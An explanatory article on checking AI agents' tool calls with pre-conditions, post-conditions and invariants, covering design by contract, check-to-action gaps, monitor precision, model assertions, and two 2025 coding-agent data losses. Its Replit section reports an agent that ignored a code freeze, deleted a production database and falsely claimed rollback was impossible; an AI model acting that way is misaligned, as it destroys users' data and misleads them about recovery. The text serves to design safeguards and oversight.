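# Pre-condition and post-condition checks on the operations of AI systems

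## What pre-conditions and post-conditions are and how they are checked

A pre-condition is a statement that must be true before an operation runs, and a post-condition is one that must be true afterwards. Programmers have attached such conditions to ordinary software since the 1960s. A program that pays out cash might have the pre-condition "the account holds at least this amount" and the post-condition "the balance has fallen by exactly this amount". Both are predicates, which are statements about a system's state that are either true or false. An invariant is a predicate that must be true before and after every operation. An operation's pre-conditions, post-conditions and invariants together form its contract.

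AI agents have given the technique a new use. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and software carries them out. The model proposes an action by producing text that names a tool and fills in its arguments, such as a command to run or a record to change. This proposed action is called a tool call. The harness, which is the ordinary code around the model, runs the tool call and returns the result, and the model then chooses its next action. The harness can therefore test a predicate before it runs each action and again before it returns the result.

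Suppose a customer paid an online shop 80 dollars for an order, one item arrived broken, and she wants 30 dollars back. The shop's customer-service agent can call a tool, `refund(order, amount)`, which moves money from the shop's account to the customer's. The model may propose 800 dollars or pick somebody else's order. The tool may also pay twice and still return "success". That would be a silent failure, which is an operation that takes effect wrongly and raises no error.

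### The Hoare triple

The usual notation goes back to Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), which used axioms and rules of inference to reason about programs. Hoare wrote P{Q}R, but later authors write {P} C {Q} and call it a Hoare triple. It means that if predicate P is true before command C runs, then predicate Q is true when C has finished. *FM-Agent* (2026), a paper on verifying large software systems, gives the example {x > 0} y := x + 1 {y > 1}. If x is positive before the assignment, y is greater than 1 after it.

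A post-condition can easily be too loose. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models write post-conditions, specifies a function that finds the largest number in a list. The pre-condition is that the list has at least one element. The post-condition is that the returned value is in the list and no element exceeds it. Without the first requirement, a function could return any number larger than every element and still pass.

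Hoare's triple guarantees Q only if the program finishes. His example program divides x by y through repeated subtraction and has no pre-condition. If y is 0, the loop never ends, but the triple is still valid because there is no final state in which Q could be false. Similarly, a refund call that hangs forever violates no post-condition, so an agent's harness needs a separate time limit to catch it.

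Triples can also be chained. If {P} F₁ {R} and {R} F₂ {Q} both hold, then {P} F₁; F₂ {Q} holds, because the post-condition of the first step serves as the pre-condition of the second. *FM-Agent* uses this rule to verify each function alone and then combine the results into a guarantee for the whole program. The rule also seems to suit an agent's run, which is a sequence of steps, but the steps performed by the model are less certain to satisfy their post-conditions.

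### Who owes which condition

Bertrand Meyer built these conditions into a programming language, Eiffel, and named the method "design by contract". In *Applying "Design by Contract"*, Meyer (1992) compared a call between two pieces of software to hiring a courier in Paris. The client must pay 100 francs and hand over a package that weighs at most 5 kilograms and measures at most 2 meters in any dimension. The courier must deliver it within four hours. Each side's obligation benefits the other. For example, the courier never has to deal with a package that is too heavy or hasn't been paid for.

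In software, the caller is responsible for meeting the pre-condition and the routine it calls is responsible for meeting the post-condition, so a violation shows where the bug is. If the pre-condition is false, the caller is at fault, and the routine need not meet the post-condition. If the pre-condition was true but the post-condition is false, the routine is at fault. At the shop, the agent is the caller and the refund tool is the routine, so a proposed refund of 800 dollars is the agent's error and a double payment is the tool's.

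Sometimes a contract also places an obligation on a third party. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) also uses refunds as an example, and divides the contract into an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee by the agent. The assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorization information, and the guarantee is that the agent then issues refunds only within the authorized limit. If the policy service supplies a wrong limit, the agent does not breach the contract by issuing an excessive refund.

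An invariant is a condition on the data rather than on a single operation. Meyer's example is a tree of linked nodes, in which the parent of a node's child must be the node itself. The invariant must hold when a program creates the tree, and every routine that callers can use must preserve it. In effect, Meyer adds the invariant to the pre-condition and post-condition of each of these routines. A routine may break the invariant while rearranging links, as long as it restores it before exiting.

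### A contract for the refund tool

The shop records the order's total (80 dollars), the amount already refunded (0), and its own account balance (say 500). A contract for the tool could read as follows.

```
refund(order, amount)

before:  the customer has paid for the order
         amount > 0
         amount ≤ total − refunded

after:   refunded = old(refunded) + amount
         balance  = old(balance) − amount
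         total    = old(total)

always:  0 ≤ refunded ≤ total
```

The word `old` refers to the value that a quantity had just before the call. Eiffel has the same construct, and Meyer allowed it only in post-conditions. The harness has to record this value before the call, because once the refund has gone through, the account shows 470 dollars and the earlier balance of 500 can't be determined from that number alone.

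Models often make mistakes with snapshots. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026), another benchmark of model-written post-conditions, examined 50 incorrect sets from GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 and attributed 54% of the failures to misuse of the specification language or its functions. In more than half of the Java mistakes in that group, the model applied `old` to a variable that did not exist before the call. The equivalent mistake for a refund would be `old(receipt.amount)`, because the refund creates the receipt.

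The table shows the results of checking the contract on a correct $30 refund, a $30 refund that the tool pays out twice, and a proposed $800 refund.

| Condition | Correct refund of 30 | Tool pays 30 twice | Model proposes 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer has paid | true | true | true |
| amount > 0 | true | true | true |
| amount ≤ total − refunded | 30 ≤ 80, true | 30 ≤ 80, true | 800 ≤ 80, **false** |
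| refunded = old(refunded) + amount | 30 = 0 + 30, true | 30 = 0 + 30, true | call does not run |
| balance = old(balance) − amount | 470 = 500 − 30, true | 440 = 500 − 30, **false** | call does not run |
| total = old(total) | 80 = 80, true | 80 = 80, true | call does not run |
| 0 ≤ refunded ≤ total, after the call | 0 ≤ 30 ≤ 80, true | 0 ≤ 30 ≤ 80, true | call does not run |

In the double payment, the tool recorded the refund in the order once but sent the money twice. The order record looks correct, the invariant holds and the tool returns "success". Only the post-condition that compares the new balance with a snapshot of the old one reveals the error.

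*ToolGate* (2026), a system that puts contracts on the tools that language models use, defines a post-condition as a predicate over the state before the call and the result that the tool returns. Such a condition can reject a malformed or implausible result. Because it doesn't examine the state after the call, it can detect a double payment only if the result contains some trace of it, such as the new balance.

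The invariant catches a different kind of error. Suppose that after the correct refund, a clerk uses another tool to remove an item from the order, and the total drops from 80 to 20 dollars. The editing tool may satisfy its own post-condition ("the item is gone and the total matches the remaining items"), and nobody has called the refund tool again. But the shop has now refunded 30 dollars on a 20-dollar order, which violates the invariant, so checking the invariant after the editing tool runs catches the error.

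No condition in this contract checks whether the customer deserved the money. If the item arrived intact and the model accepted a false complaint, every condition is still met. Somebody could add a pre-condition such as "a photograph shows the damage", but software could not check this condition with a lookup alone, and a person or another model would have to judge the photograph.

### Proving a condition and testing it

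One can check a contract by proving that it holds for all runs or by testing whether it holds on the current run. Hoare, who wanted proofs, argued that a program's properties follow in principle from its text, and contrasted this with the usual habit of trying a program on particular cases until the programmer believes that it will always work. *StateMirror* (2026), a paper on detecting bad tool calls by coding agents, makes the same distinction between tools that analyze a program without running it, such as Dafny and Frama-C, and run-time monitoring.

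A small proof shows what the difference amounts to. Suppose that the refund tool meets its post-conditions and that the invariant is true before the call. The pre-condition limits the amount to total − old(refunded). Then:

refunded = old(refunded) + amount ≤ old(refunded) + total − old(refunded) = total

The amount is positive, so the new figure cannot fall below 0 either, and the total has not changed. This shows, without running any code, that the invariant still holds after every valid refund, whatever the order or amount.

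But the proof assumes that the tool's post-conditions hold. Proving them would require reasoning through both the tool's code and the payment provider's, and a shop rarely has the provider's code. Hoare acknowledged this kind of dependence, noting that full reliance on a proved program also requires a correct compiler and correct hardware.

A run-time test needs far less. The harness subtracts the balance after the refund from the balance before it. If the refund was paid twice, the difference won't match the amount due, whatever caused the error. However, the test covers only this one refund, and a post-condition test finds the error only after the money has left.

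### Why a model's output needs a test every time

We cannot prove that a language model's reply will meet a post-condition. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the Hoare triple to the model call itself. The command C is M(π(x)), where the program fills a prompt template π with its current state x and the model M answers. A post-condition for this command might be that the reply names a tool the program offered, or that the amount in the reply does not exceed what remains on the order.

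In a conventional function, code determines the behavior, so a programmer can show once that the post-condition holds, and callers can then rely on it. No code determines a model's reply, which can vary between runs with the same input. Text in the input can also steer the reply, including instructions that an attacker has planted in a customer's message. Testing the model in advance samples its behavior but doesn't guarantee that the next reply will meet the post-condition. Weng and colleagues conclude that the post-condition of a model call "holds only where the program checks it".

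Writing "never refund more than the remaining amount" into the prompt does not alter this. The sentence becomes part of the input, and the model may follow it nearly always, but nothing forces the next reply to comply. (A harness can also withhold a tool from the model entirely, which is the strongest of several levels of assurance.)

The chaining rule shows that the test belongs between the model call and the refund tool. The model call should produce a proposal that satisfies R, "the amount does not exceed what remains", which is the refund tool's pre-condition. Meyer pointed out that a caller need not test a pre-condition that the preceding step already guarantees, and to avoid redundant tests he made it an absolute rule never to put the same condition in both a routine's pre-condition and its body. His argument works when the preceding step is reliable code, but a model's proposal may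 not satisfy R, so the harness has to test R before it passes the call on.

Eiffel's default setting fits this situation fairly well. It checked pre-conditions but not post-conditions, because a released library was expected to have few bugs left, while a new program calling it might have many. A language model calling a tool resembles a new program that never matures. The double payment is a reason to check the tool's post-conditions as well.

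### The steps of a run-time check

The harness first intercepts the model's proposed call, `refund(order 1042, 30)`, and holds it without executing it yet. This works only if there is no other route to the tool. If the agent can also send a request to the payment provider from a command line, that request bypasses the refund tool's contract.

Then the harness reads the state used in the conditions: the order's total, the amount refunded so far, and the shop's balance. It should read these from the database, not the conversation, because the model's account of the order may be out of date or invented. It should also take the snapshots at this point. *StateMirror* defines the relevant state for a coding agent as the state of the workspace and the harness immediately before the action.

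*StateMirror* then evaluates a proposed action a in state s by forming a set, H(a, s), of the predicates that the action assumes but that are false in s. It classifies the action as a hallucinated tool call if the set is not empty. For the 800-dollar proposal, the set contains one predicate, "amount ≤ total − refunded". A set is more useful than a yes or no because the harness can pass it to the model as the reason for a refusal.

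Evaluating a condition must not change anything. Hoare assumed in his rules that conditions have no side effects, and Meyer warned that any function inside a condition must leave the current state unchanged. For example, a check that tests the payment connection by refunding one cent would corrupt the balance it is meant to protect.

A check's verdict is true, false, or, if the database does not respond, for example, unknown. Conditions on whole sequences of actions can require finer verdicts. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* uses four, because the agent may still meet an outstanding obligation with a later action.

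Finally, the harness responds to the result, and its options depend on whether the check ran before or after the call. Before the call, the harness can block it, warn a person, or return the false predicates to the model and let it try again. After the call, it is too late to block, and a retry may make things worse. If the balance is wrong because the tool paid twice, another attempt pays a third time. The harness may be able to undo the operation, but reversing a payment is an operation that can also fail and needs its own contract, and an email to the customer cannot be unsent. The harness can also just log the verdict, linked to the call, and let the agent continue. Logging alone makes sense for a new contract, when nobody yet knows how often its conditions are false for harmless reasons.

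For a post-condition, the harness repeats the reading and the evaluation once the tool has returned, this time with the snapshots at hand.

### The gap between check and action

Suppose the customer has two chat windows open, with a different agent in each, and asks both for a 50-dollar refund. Each harness reads that the shop has refunded 0 dollars so far, finds that 50 ≤ 80, and lets its call run. The shop pays out 100 dollars on an 80-dollar order. Both checks were correct when they ran, but one refund changed the total between the other agent's check and its refund.

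A pre-condition can hold when it is checked but no longer hold when the operation runs. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem. Meyer described a version of it in 1992, in which a program checks that a queue has room, but another processor fills the last place before the program inserts its item. He conceded that pre-conditions may need a different interpretation when several processes run in parallel.

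Agents widen the gap between the check and the use because the model often has to produce its next action in between. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) looked for this problem in AgentDojo, a test environment with simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. They reviewed by hand the 66 tasks that involve at least two tool calls and no planted instructions, and found 56 in which an early call reads something that a later call assumes is unchanged. The count measures possible exposure, not successful attacks, but it suggests that most multi-step office work has this pattern.

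Their most effective remedy was to combine the reading tool and the acting tool into one, with no model reasoning in between. In the messaging environment, this cut the average interval between reading and acting from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. They describe the combined call as atomic, meaning indivisible, but another process could still write during those 0.07 seconds.

The agent has less control in a browser, where a price may refresh or an advertisement may slide over a button while the model is still planning its click. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, define the vulnerability as a page change between check time and use time that makes the same action refer to a different element or value. Browsers have no standard mechanism that lets an outside program freeze a page while it decides. Jiang and colleagues' system therefore records changes to the page during planning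 and inspects the record immediately before the action. If a relevant change has occurred, the system aborts the action and notifies the user. This shortens the gap between check and action from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (July 2026), a review, lists only these two papers in its category for the problem.

The shop can close the gap completely for its own records, because it controls the database. Before it sends any money, the refund tool can check the remaining amount and record the refund in a single indivisible database operation. The second agent's 50-dollar refund then fails the check, because only 30 dollars remain. The harness can keep its earlier check so that the model gets a quick, clear refusal. This breaks Meyer's rule against checking the same condition in two places, but the duplication is worthwhile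 here.

### False alarms, misses and broken checks

A check can give a false alarm, by reporting a violation when nothing is wrong, or a miss, by letting a real failure pass. The refund contract gives a false alarm if another customer buys something for 20 dollars while the refund is running. The balance ends at 490 instead of 470, so the post-condition on the balance is false even though the refund was correct. Loosening the condition to "the balance has changed" would prevent this false alarm but would also let the double payment through. It would be better to check that the account's ledger contains exactly one new entry for this order and that its amount is 30 dollars.

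Precision and recall measure the two kinds of error over many operations.

- Precision is the share of alarms that point to a real failure.
- Recall is the share of real failures that raise an alarm.

In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 refunds, 20 are faulty. A check raises 25 alarms, of which 15 are justified and 10 are false, and it misses 5 faulty refunds. Its precision is 15/25, or 60%, and its recall is 15/20, or 75%. Only about 1% of the 980 sound refunds set off an alarm, but 40% of the alarms are false because sound refunds are so much more common than faulty ones. People who handle such alarms all day may start to dismiss them without checking, and may then miss some of the justified ones.

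A monitor's recall can be very low. Lilienthal and Hong built one that flags pairs of tool calls prone to the check-to-action gap. It caught 25% of the vulnerable cases in the benchmark's reference sequences and 14% in the sequences the agent planned itself. They attribute this to the monitor using only tool descriptions, without the user's request or the agent's plan.

A check can also fail to return a result, because the database times out or the code that evaluates the predicate crashes. A fail-open check then lets the operation proceed, and a fail-closed check stops it. If the refund check fails closed during a database outage, no customer gets money back until someone repairs the database. If it fails open, refunds continue with no limit on the amount, and an attacker who can overload the database can remove the limit. Most shops would presumably accept the delay for payments, but failing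 open does little harm when the check covers only the wording of a greeting. A post-condition check runs too late to hold back the refund, so failing closed only keeps the agent from taking its next step until someone has read the balance.

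## Two data losses by coding agents in July 2025

A coding agent edits files and runs commands, so a wrong step can destroy data as well as produce bad code. In July 2025, two users reported such losses within days of each other. One reported losing a folder of files while using Gemini CLI, Google's agent for the command line. The other reported that the agent of Replit, a platform for building and hosting software, had deleted a live database. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion. The evidence for the Gemini loss is the user's own account and session log, and other programmers have disputed his explanation of it.

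### Gemini CLI and the missing folder

Anuraag Gupta is a product lead at the cybersecurity firm Cyware, not a developer, according to Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*, which cites Mashable. He was comparing Gemini CLI with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* dates the incident to 21 July. Gupta asked Gemini CLI to rename the folder it was running in and move that folder's files into a folder named "anuraag_xyz project".

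This account follows the post-mortem that Gupta published on 25 July, as retold in WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025). The agent could not rename the folder it was running in, so it proposed to create a new one and move the files there. It ran `mkdir`, the command that creates a folder. No folder appeared, but the agent carried on as if one had. It then ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`, which was meant to move every file in the current folder into the new folder, one level up. Gupta concluded that, because the new folder did not exist, Windows renamed each file in turn to "anuraag_xyz project", so that each one overwrote the last and only one file survived. When he asked the agent to undo the move, it tried to retrieve the files from the folder that had never existed.

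| Operation | Condition that was false | Effect of checking it |
|---|---|---|
| Create the folder | After: the folder exists | The run stops before any file moves |
| Move the files | Before: the destination is an existing folder | The move does not run |
| Move the files | After: every file is in the destination folder | The harness reports the loss |
| Undo the move | Before: the folder to restore from exists | The harness reports that there is nothing to restore |

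Gupta's explanation of the loss is less reliable than his report that it happened. He wrote it with the help of AI and admitted that he knew almost nothing about how the Windows command works. Programmers on the forum Hacker News disputed it. One said that Windows aborts with an error when told to move several files to a missing folder, and another said that it creates the folder. A third pointed out that if Gupta were right, one file with the folder's name should have remained, but the session's output showed no such file.

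The manuals don't settle the question. According to Microsoft's documentation, `move` asks before overwriting a file, except in a batch script. That page does not describe the chain of renamings that Gupta attributes to it. It is also uncertain which command ran. The AI Incident Database links to a log labelled as a PowerShell conversation, and in PowerShell, according to tldr's *move*, `move` is an alias for a different command.

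Nobody in the thread established why `mkdir` failed either. One reader guessed that the parent folder was outside the area where Gemini CLI let the agent write.

The first check in the table doesn't depend on any of these explanations. The harness looks for the folder and stops the run if it can't find it. This would help only if the folder really was missing, though, and one reader suspected that the move had worked and the agent had then searched in the wrong place. In that case, the first two checks would pass, but the post-condition on the move, which lists the files at the destination, would have shown Gupta that he had lost nothing.

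A harness could also rely on the exit code, a number that a command returns when it finishes, with 0 meaning success. This takes less work than inspecting the disk, but the exit code can be wrong. The agent wrote that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently", and if the command did return 0 despite failing, only inspecting the disk could have revealed the failure. Gupta called the missing step a "read-after-write" check.

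Gupta also filed a bug report with the Gemini CLI project on GitHub, according to WinBuzzer.

### Replit and the code freeze

Jason Lemkin, a software investor and the founder of SaaStr, had spent nine days building an app around a database of business contacts, according to a press account reposted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. He then told Replit's agent to freeze the code, but when he came back, the agent had erased the database. He reported the loss on X on 18 July.

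Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* identifies the operation as a database push. Such a command usually changes a database to match the code's description of its tables, and it may drop tables to do so. The agent's instructions, in the project file replit.md, were to make "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission" and to show all proposed changes first.

When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent wrongly replied that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. LatestLY reproduces his later post reporting that the rollback worked, and The Stack quotes a description of the feature that includes database changes. The data was recovered, but the method is unclear because Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual. Hackaday had already reported that Replit had no rollback features and that everything was gone.

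| Operation | Condition that was false | Effect of checking it |
|---|---|---|
| Begin a change | Before: no freeze is in force, or a person has approved the change | The command does not run |
| Push to the database | Before: the target is not production, or a person has approved | The command does not run |
| Push to the database | After: the tables still hold the rows they held before | The harness reports the deletion |
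| Tell the user that rollback is impossible | Before: no backup can restore the database | The user learns that a backup exists |

"Production" means the live system that real users depend on, as opposed to the development copy on which programmers try things out.

Much of the press coverage relied on the agent's admissions. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and rated the damage at 95 out of 100. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* quotes its admission of a catastrophic error of judgment. These statements are poor evidence of why the agent ran the command, because a model produces such text when a user asks what went wrong, and the same conversation contained the false statement about rollback.

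The better evidence is a 20 July post by Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, who wrote that an agent "in development deleted data from the production database". He called this unacceptable and said it should never be possible. He added that Replit had backups and had begun to separate development and production databases automatically. Fortune also lists better rollback and a new "planning-only" mode, in which users can work with the agent without risking live code. NDTV reports that Masad offered Lemkin a refund and promised a post-mortem.

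The separation matters for the second condition in the table, "the target is not production". If the agent's everyday work and the live app share one database, that condition is false for every database command. A harness that enforced it would have stopped the agent's legitimate work too, or asked Lemkin for approval so often that he would probably have stopped reading the requests. With two databases, the harness can check the condition by comparing addresses. Replit can also withhold the live database's password from the agent, in which case the check hardly matters.

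The freeze had a different weakness in that it existed only as an instruction in the prompt, which a model may not follow. For a freeze to work as a pre-condition, the user has to set it somewhere the harness can read but the model cannot change, such as a switch in the interface. Approval likewise has to come from the user's own action, such as a click, rather than from the model's statement that the user has agreed.

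### Why a post-condition comes too late

A post-condition check can only protect data the agent has not yet changed. After a failed `mkdir`, every file is still in its old place, so a check then prevents the whole loss. A check after the database push is just as accurate, but the push has already deleted the rows.

In Hoare's notation, the two steps of the Gemini case should chain together:

{the parent folder is writable} `mkdir` {the folder exists}

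{the folder exists} `move` {every file is in the folder}

Checking between the two steps that the folder existed would have been enough to prevent Gupta's data loss. Running the check immediately before the move is a little safer, because it also covers cases where the agent skips `mkdir` or another program deletes the folder after it is created. The harness therefore has to test the conditions for an irreversible operation before the operation runs. A post-condition on an earlier step helps only if it establishes one of those conditions and nothing has changed since.

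A late check still has some value. One reader of Gupta's log noted that the asterisk matches files but not subfolders, which is probably why the agent moved the subfolders with further commands. A post-condition check on the first move would have come too late to save the files, but it could have saved the subfolders. An early report can also help with recovery. In *CRITICAL BUG*, an unverified post on Google's developer forum, a user says that Google's Antigravity agent wiped his personal folders without sending them to the Recycle Bin. The agent urged him to turn the computer off, because Windows keeps writing temporary files, which can overwrite the deleted ones.

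Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists financial transactions, sent messages, and deleting or overwriting data as irreversible. It treats actions in a test environment or a sandbox (a closed-off area that confines a program's effects) as reversible. The report argues that irreversible actions call for more reliable real-time controls, and that developers should layer these before an action, during it and across steps, since no single control catches everything.

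This list is a sensible default, but the two incidents don't fit it neatly. A moved file can normally be moved back. By Gupta's account, the move became destructive only because the folder was missing. The deletion in Lemkin's case looked permanent but could be reversed. Whether an operation can be undone depends on the state of the system as well as the command, so the harness has to check at the time of the call.

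One participant in the frontpage thread suggested big warnings before any action that has no rollback command. As a pre-condition, this would be "a copy exists from which the data can be restored, or a person has approved". This check alone would have allowed the Replit push, because a backup existed, and the damage would have been the time needed to restore the data. It would have stopped Gupta's move if no other copy of his files existed.

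The copy has to be kept where the agent can't delete it. Several programmers in the thread save their work in Git, a version-control system, before every prompt. But Git stores its history in a folder inside the project, and an agent can delete that folder, so one of them also regularly copies everything to another place. A sandbox alone would not have saved Gupta's files, because they were inside the project folder, which the agent had to be able to change to do its job.

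### Would anyone have written these conditions beforehand?

The missing condition is easy to name after an accident, but somebody writing contracts in June 2025 would have had no reason to think about this particular folder or push. A fairer test is whether a contract written for the tool in general, without knowledge of the accident, would have included the condition.

The only purpose of `mkdir` is to create a folder, so the first post-condition in any contract for it would be that the folder exists.

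The pre-condition on `move` is harder to write. It should require the destination to be an existing folder only when there are several files to move. People also use `move` to rename things, and in that case the destination should not exist yet, so a contract that always required an existing folder would raise a false alarm at every renaming. The Linux equivalent, `mv`, already enforces the condition for several files. One programmer in the thread posted a test in which `mv` would not move three files to a folder that did not exist.

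When `mv` is given a single file and a target folder that doesn't exist, it renames the file without warning. An agent that moved Gupta's files one at a time would therefore satisfy the narrower condition on every call and still overwrite each file with the next. A second condition, that no file already exists at the target path, would prevent this. The first file would be renamed "anuraag_xyz project", the check would stop the second move, and Gupta would have lost nothing. This condition was also in use before the incident, since Microsoft's prompt before overwriting tests the same thing. However, the prompt is skipped in batch scripts, which is a problem for agents, and one reader suspected that Gemini CLI ran its commands that way.

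The move command itself can also enforce the condition. Another programmer showed that when the target ends in a backslash, Windows treats it as a folder and refuses the move if the folder is missing. He added that nobody can be sure the model will type the backslash. A harness could offer the model a separate tool for moving files into folders and add the backslash automatically.

In the Replit case, the objection fails for the freeze condition because Lemkin had written it down before the accident. Any author of a contract for a database tool might think of the production condition, which protects the live database, but the tool cannot apply it until somebody labels which database is live.

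Gemini CLI did have one very general pre-condition, the user's approval. Osmani's *Gemini CLI Tips and Tricks* explains that the tool shows each proposed command and asks the user to accept or reject it. In principle this covers every possible accident, but it relies on a user who may not know the state of the disk. A careful user could have read `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"` and found nothing wrong with it, since the command doesn't show whether the folder exists. Users also get tired of being asked. Fortune (2026) reports that some coders let the agent make more decisions alone, partly to save time. A prompt that appeared only when a check had failed, with a message such as "the destination folder does not exist", would interrupt users less and give them a specific problem to judge.

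The last condition in the Replit table does rely on hindsight. Contracts are attached to tool calls, but the agent claimed that rollback was impossible in an ordinary chat message. Few people writing contracts would have thought to check that claim against the list of backups, even though a user who believed it might have given up on data that was still there.

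## Assertions on the outputs of vision and medical models

After a coding agent runs `mkdir`, its harness can check the disk for the new folder. A vision model's output can't be checked this way. Suppose the model draws a box around each car in a video. The obvious post-condition is that every car has a box and every box contains a car, but software can't check that without knowing where the cars are, which is what the model is supposed to find out. People can label some images later, but a fleet of cars records far more than anyone could label.

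*Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) proposed testing whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other. If a car is in the first and third frames of a video, it was almost certainly in the second too, so a missing bounding box in the second frame suggests an error even though nobody has labelled the video. The paper called these tests model assertions, after the assertions programmers put in ordinary code.

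### A function that returns a score

A model assertion is a function that takes the recent inputs and outputs of one or more models and returns a severity score. The score can be just 0 or 1, a count, or another number. By convention, 0 means the assertion abstains, so this score is closer to the verdict "unknown" than to "true". The scores only need to rank the suspect outputs.

One example comes from self-driving cars, which often carry both a camera and a LIDAR sensor, which measures distances with laser pulses. Each sensor has its own detection model. The assertion's score is the number of LIDAR boxes that overlap no camera box. A car that only the camera model finds doesn't affect this score, so a full comparison would also have to count the camera boxes that overlap no LIDAR box.

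Most of these assertions are post-conditions, because they check the model's output. Kang and colleagues also allow checks on the input, such as whether every field is present, and call these preconditions.

To check that outputs are consistent over time, a developer supplies two short functions and a time limit, T. The first function gives each output an identifier, so that boxes around the same car in different frames have the same identifier. The second lists the attributes that should stay the same, such as the object's class. The assertion fires if an attribute differs between outputs with the same identifier, or if an object switches between present and absent more than once within T.

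### A flickering car in five frames

Suppose a street camera records 10 frames per second and the developer sets T to 1 second. The table shows what the detector reports in five frames. A dash means no box.

| What is on the street | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Assertion | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A parked car in plain view | car | car | – | car | car | fires | wrong in frame 3 |
| A parked car in plain view | car | car | truck | car | car | fires | wrong in frame 3 |
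| A car that a passing van hides in frame 3 | car | car | – | car | car | fires | correct |
| One car leaves, another arrives, and both get the same identifier | car | car | – | car | car | fires | correct |
| A parked car in plain view | – | – | – | – | – | silent | wrong in all five |

In the first row, the car disappears after frame 2 and returns in frame 4, which makes two switches in 0.2 seconds. The assertion allows a single disappearance, because cars drive away, so it can't fire until frame 4. That delay doesn't matter for logging errors, but it might matter if a car's braking depends on the assertion.

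The hidden car produces the same boxes as the case in the first row, but here the alarm is false. An assertion that checks only the boxes cannot distinguish the two cases, so the developer would have to make it check the images as well or accept some false alarms. When two cars share one identifier, the detector is also right, and the fault is in the code that assigns identifiers.

When an assertion fires, the software can propose a correction. It replaces "truck" with the most common class, "car", and it can fill the gap in frame 3 with a box halfway between the boxes in frames 2 and 4. The same rule would add a box for the hidden car where the image shows only a van.

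A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 shows why an assertion that an object's class stays the same needs an identifier that persists when the class changes. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, an Uber test car detected a woman pushing a bicycle 5.6 seconds before it hit her. The software then classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other". An assertion on her class could have fired at the first change, 5.2 seconds before impact. But the software ignored an object's tracking history whenever its class changed, so an assertion that took its identifiers from that history would have had no earlier class to compare with the new one. Choosing the most common class wouldn't have helped either, because the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

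Concern about false alarms also played a part in the crash. Uber had designed the software to hold back emergency braking for one second so that the car would not brake hard for hazards that did not exist.

### How often the alarms were right

Kang and colleagues wrote six assertions for four kinds of data: television news, night video from a street camera, camera and LIDAR data from driving, and electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. The longest assertion took 60 lines of code, including its helper functions. For each assertion, they picked 50 flagged examples at random and checked by hand whether the model had made an error.

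| Assertion | Fires when | Data | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| news | a face changes identity, gender or hair color within a scene | television news | 100% |
| ECG | the diagnosis switches to another class and back within 30 seconds | heart recordings | 100% |
| flicker | an object disappears and soon returns | street video | 96% |
| appear | an object shows up only briefly | street video | 88% |
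| multibox | three boxes overlap heavily | street video, driving | 100% |
| agree | camera and LIDAR boxes do not match | driving | 98% |

All eight false alarms from the flicker and appear assertions came from the code that assigns identifiers. If errors in that code count as real errors, both assertions reach 100% precision. With a sample of only 50, though, even an assertion with no false alarms could have an underlying false-alarm rate of about 6%. The television researchers had also supplied footage they already knew to be problematic.

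The assertions found errors that a simpler monitor would overlook. Detectors usually give each box a confidence score, and a monitor can flag boxes with low scores. On the street video, however, some of the errors the assertions caught were at the 94th percentile of confidence among all boxes. An object the detector misses may have no box to score. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, tried a confidence monitor on a LIDAR detector that sometimes missed road users ahead of the car, and the monitor did worse than chance. They suggest that frames with a miss tend to contain more objects, which raises the highest confidence score in the frame.

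Assertions with high precision can still miss many errors. Kang and colleagues measured recall in one small test on human labels. They bought labels for 1,000 frames of the street video from the labelling company Scale AI and found 32 wrong classes among 469 boxes. An assertion that an object should keep the same label caught 4 of the 32, a recall of 12.5%.

### Choosing flagged data for labelling

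A log of violations also lists inputs that the model handles badly, so it is a good source of training data. But several assertions may flag thousands of frames, and labeling them costs money. Kang and colleagues' selection method, BAL, collects labels in rounds, retrains the model after each round, and counts how often each assertion still fires.

Suppose 100 frames are labeled in each round. After the last retraining, the flicker assertion fired 30% less often than before, multibox fired 10% less often, and appear fired just as often. BAL spreads 25 of the next 100 frames evenly over the three assertions so that each is still sampled. It draws the other 75 in proportion to the reductions, which gives about 56 frames from flicker and 19 from multibox. Within each assertion, frames with higher severity scores are more likely to be chosen. The first round has no earlier counts for comparison,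 so BAL samples the assertions at random. If no count falls by at least 1%, BAL switches to an ordinary method, such as choosing the frames where the model is least confident.

A falling count of alarms is meant to show which errors the model can still learn to avoid. BAL also assumes that fewer alarms mean a more accurate model, but a detector that stopped finding distant cars altogether would raise fewer alarms too, because it would no longer flicker on them. Kang and colleagues offer no guarantee for BAL and tested it on labelled data instead.

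On the street video, BAL let the detector reach 62% mean average precision, a standard score for object detectors, with 40% fewer labels than random or confidence-based selection needed. The paper's claim that assertions cut labelling costs by up to 40% comes from this result. The experiment used only five rounds of 100 labelled frames, so the saving was at most 200 frames, and each trial was run only twice. BAL also beat both alternatives on the driving data. On the heart recordings, where it used a single assertion, it roughly matched confidence-based selection.

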